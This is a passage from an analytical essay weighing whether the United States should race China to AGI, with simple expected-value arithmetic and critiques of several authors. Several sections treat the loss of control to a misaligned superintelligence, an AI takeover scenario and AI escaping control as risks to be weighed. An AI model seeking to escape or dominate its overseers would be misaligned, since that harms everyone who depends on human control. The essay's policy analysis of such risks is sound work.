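In some ways, these numbers favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the larger risks only when both countries race, although a lone racer can lose control too. They also treat a mutual race as better than domination by the rival, though they concede in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than domination. If they treated domination as the better outcome, the last row would favour holding back even against a rival certain to race, a case on which they take no position.

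### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, describe three kinds of danger in a race. The first is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. They see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think American talk of a race could provoke it to try.

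In the formula, this can make p smaller than q. If America would win 80 per cent of the time at a slower pace but only 70 per cent after starting a race that China then joined in earnest, racing would make a Chinese victory more likely. It would then be the worse choice even if it added no risk of catastrophe.

The second danger is war. A race could encourage weaker nuclear states to hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Secret cyberattacks could leave a government overconfident in a crisis because it didn't know its weapons had been compromised. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes in a dispute that might lead to war anyway.

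Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless research. They observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. Campaigners who convince governments that AGI will be decisive may therefore make war more likely, unless they convince those governments equally well that AGI may be impossible to control.

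The third danger is loss of control, in which superintelligence ends up dominating both countries. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". They are right about comparisons that consider only who wins, since these leave out misalignment entirely. But the criticism doesn't apply to someone who has considered the danger and put its probability at 2 per cent. Showing that such an estimate is too low takes evidence about AI systems and how companies build them.

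They also suggest that countries share what they learn about alignment, which would help whoever is ahead. Each country has a reason to share, because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could lower the risk whether or not the countries race, provided it didn't also help the rival build more powerful AI.

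### Do the critics overstate the risk?

Some people think the fear of superintelligence is exaggerated. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described claims that it was imminent as speculative and disputed, and advised leaders not to let such claims divert resources from more certain problems. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a US-China race can end in an AI takeover, "speculative science fiction".

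This doubt weakens both sides of the comparison, because China cannot dominate the world with a superintelligence that nobody can build. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds one soon, the rival term and the misalignment term both halve, and the same policy is still better. A sceptic who wants to shrink only the misalignment term has to argue that AI will become powerful enough to rule the world and still obey its owners. That is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

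A better objection is that critics blame racing for danger that would exist anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that most of the risks exist even when only the rival races. In RAND's model, which goes furthest in this direction, a second racer adds nothing to c. Rendall and colleagues also unintentionally support the objection. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If the least cautious project decides what happens, one country's caution will achieve little unless it also restrains the others.

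Critics can also make permanent tyranny look too mild, for example by treating a rival victory as an ordinary shift in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this by giving domination the lowest payoff in their tables. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. That possibility raises v, though it doesn't make life under a foreign dictator any better.

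The weakest part of the critics' case is the assumption that a rival will slow down if its competitor does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on it, mainly because they think one country's racing convinces others to race too. There is a little evidence for this. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's talk of a race for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That shows how racing can discourage caution abroad, but it doesn't show that China would slow down if the US did.

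The reaction in Chinese state media suggests that Beijing might see an American slowdown as a trick. Like Xiang Ligang, the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) finds a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation while denying it advanced chips.

An example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose v is 0.5 and racing gives America an 80 per cent chance of winning, with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. If America and China both hold back, the risk is 5 per cent and America's chance of winning is 70 per cent. If China races alone, the risk is 20 per cent and America's chance of winning is 30 per cent. Holding back is then worth about 0.81 if China reciprocates and 0.52 if it doesn't, while racing is worth about 0.68. America should therefore hold back only if it thinks China is more than about 54 per cent likely to reciprocate. Estimating that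 likelihood is the hardest part of the decision, and critics who take Chinese restraint for granted leave it out.

### Should the more careful side lead?

Many advocates of an American lead, including Amodei and Aschenbrenner, count the risk of misalignment as a reason to want one. They may misjudge the sizes of the risks, but they do consider that AI could escape control.

Their argument works only if putting the more careful country ahead lowers the risk by more than haste raises it. In the earlier example, a Chinese AGI was 20 percentage points more likely to escape control than an American one, and making America more likely to be first cut the total risk by 8 points. If haste made both countries' systems 8 points riskier, that benefit would disappear. If the gap between the two countries were only 5 points, an increase of 2 points would be enough to cancel the benefit.

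The gap in caution between America and China may also change. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Anyone who wants America to lead because it is more careful should also object when it drops precautions to stay ahead.

### Which arguments survive?

The argument about control is the strongest, because it follows from what a rival victory means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for a larger d and a smaller p − q is also persuasive, although they don't settle how large either change should be. National self-interest can bias a comparison in either direction once future people count. Unfamiliarity and commercial motives are reasons to distrust an estimate, but neither shows what the right figure is.

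The objections that danger remains without a race and that rivals will keep going are strong against a proposal for one country to hold back alone, but much weaker against an agreement that restrains both countries and lets each check on the other.
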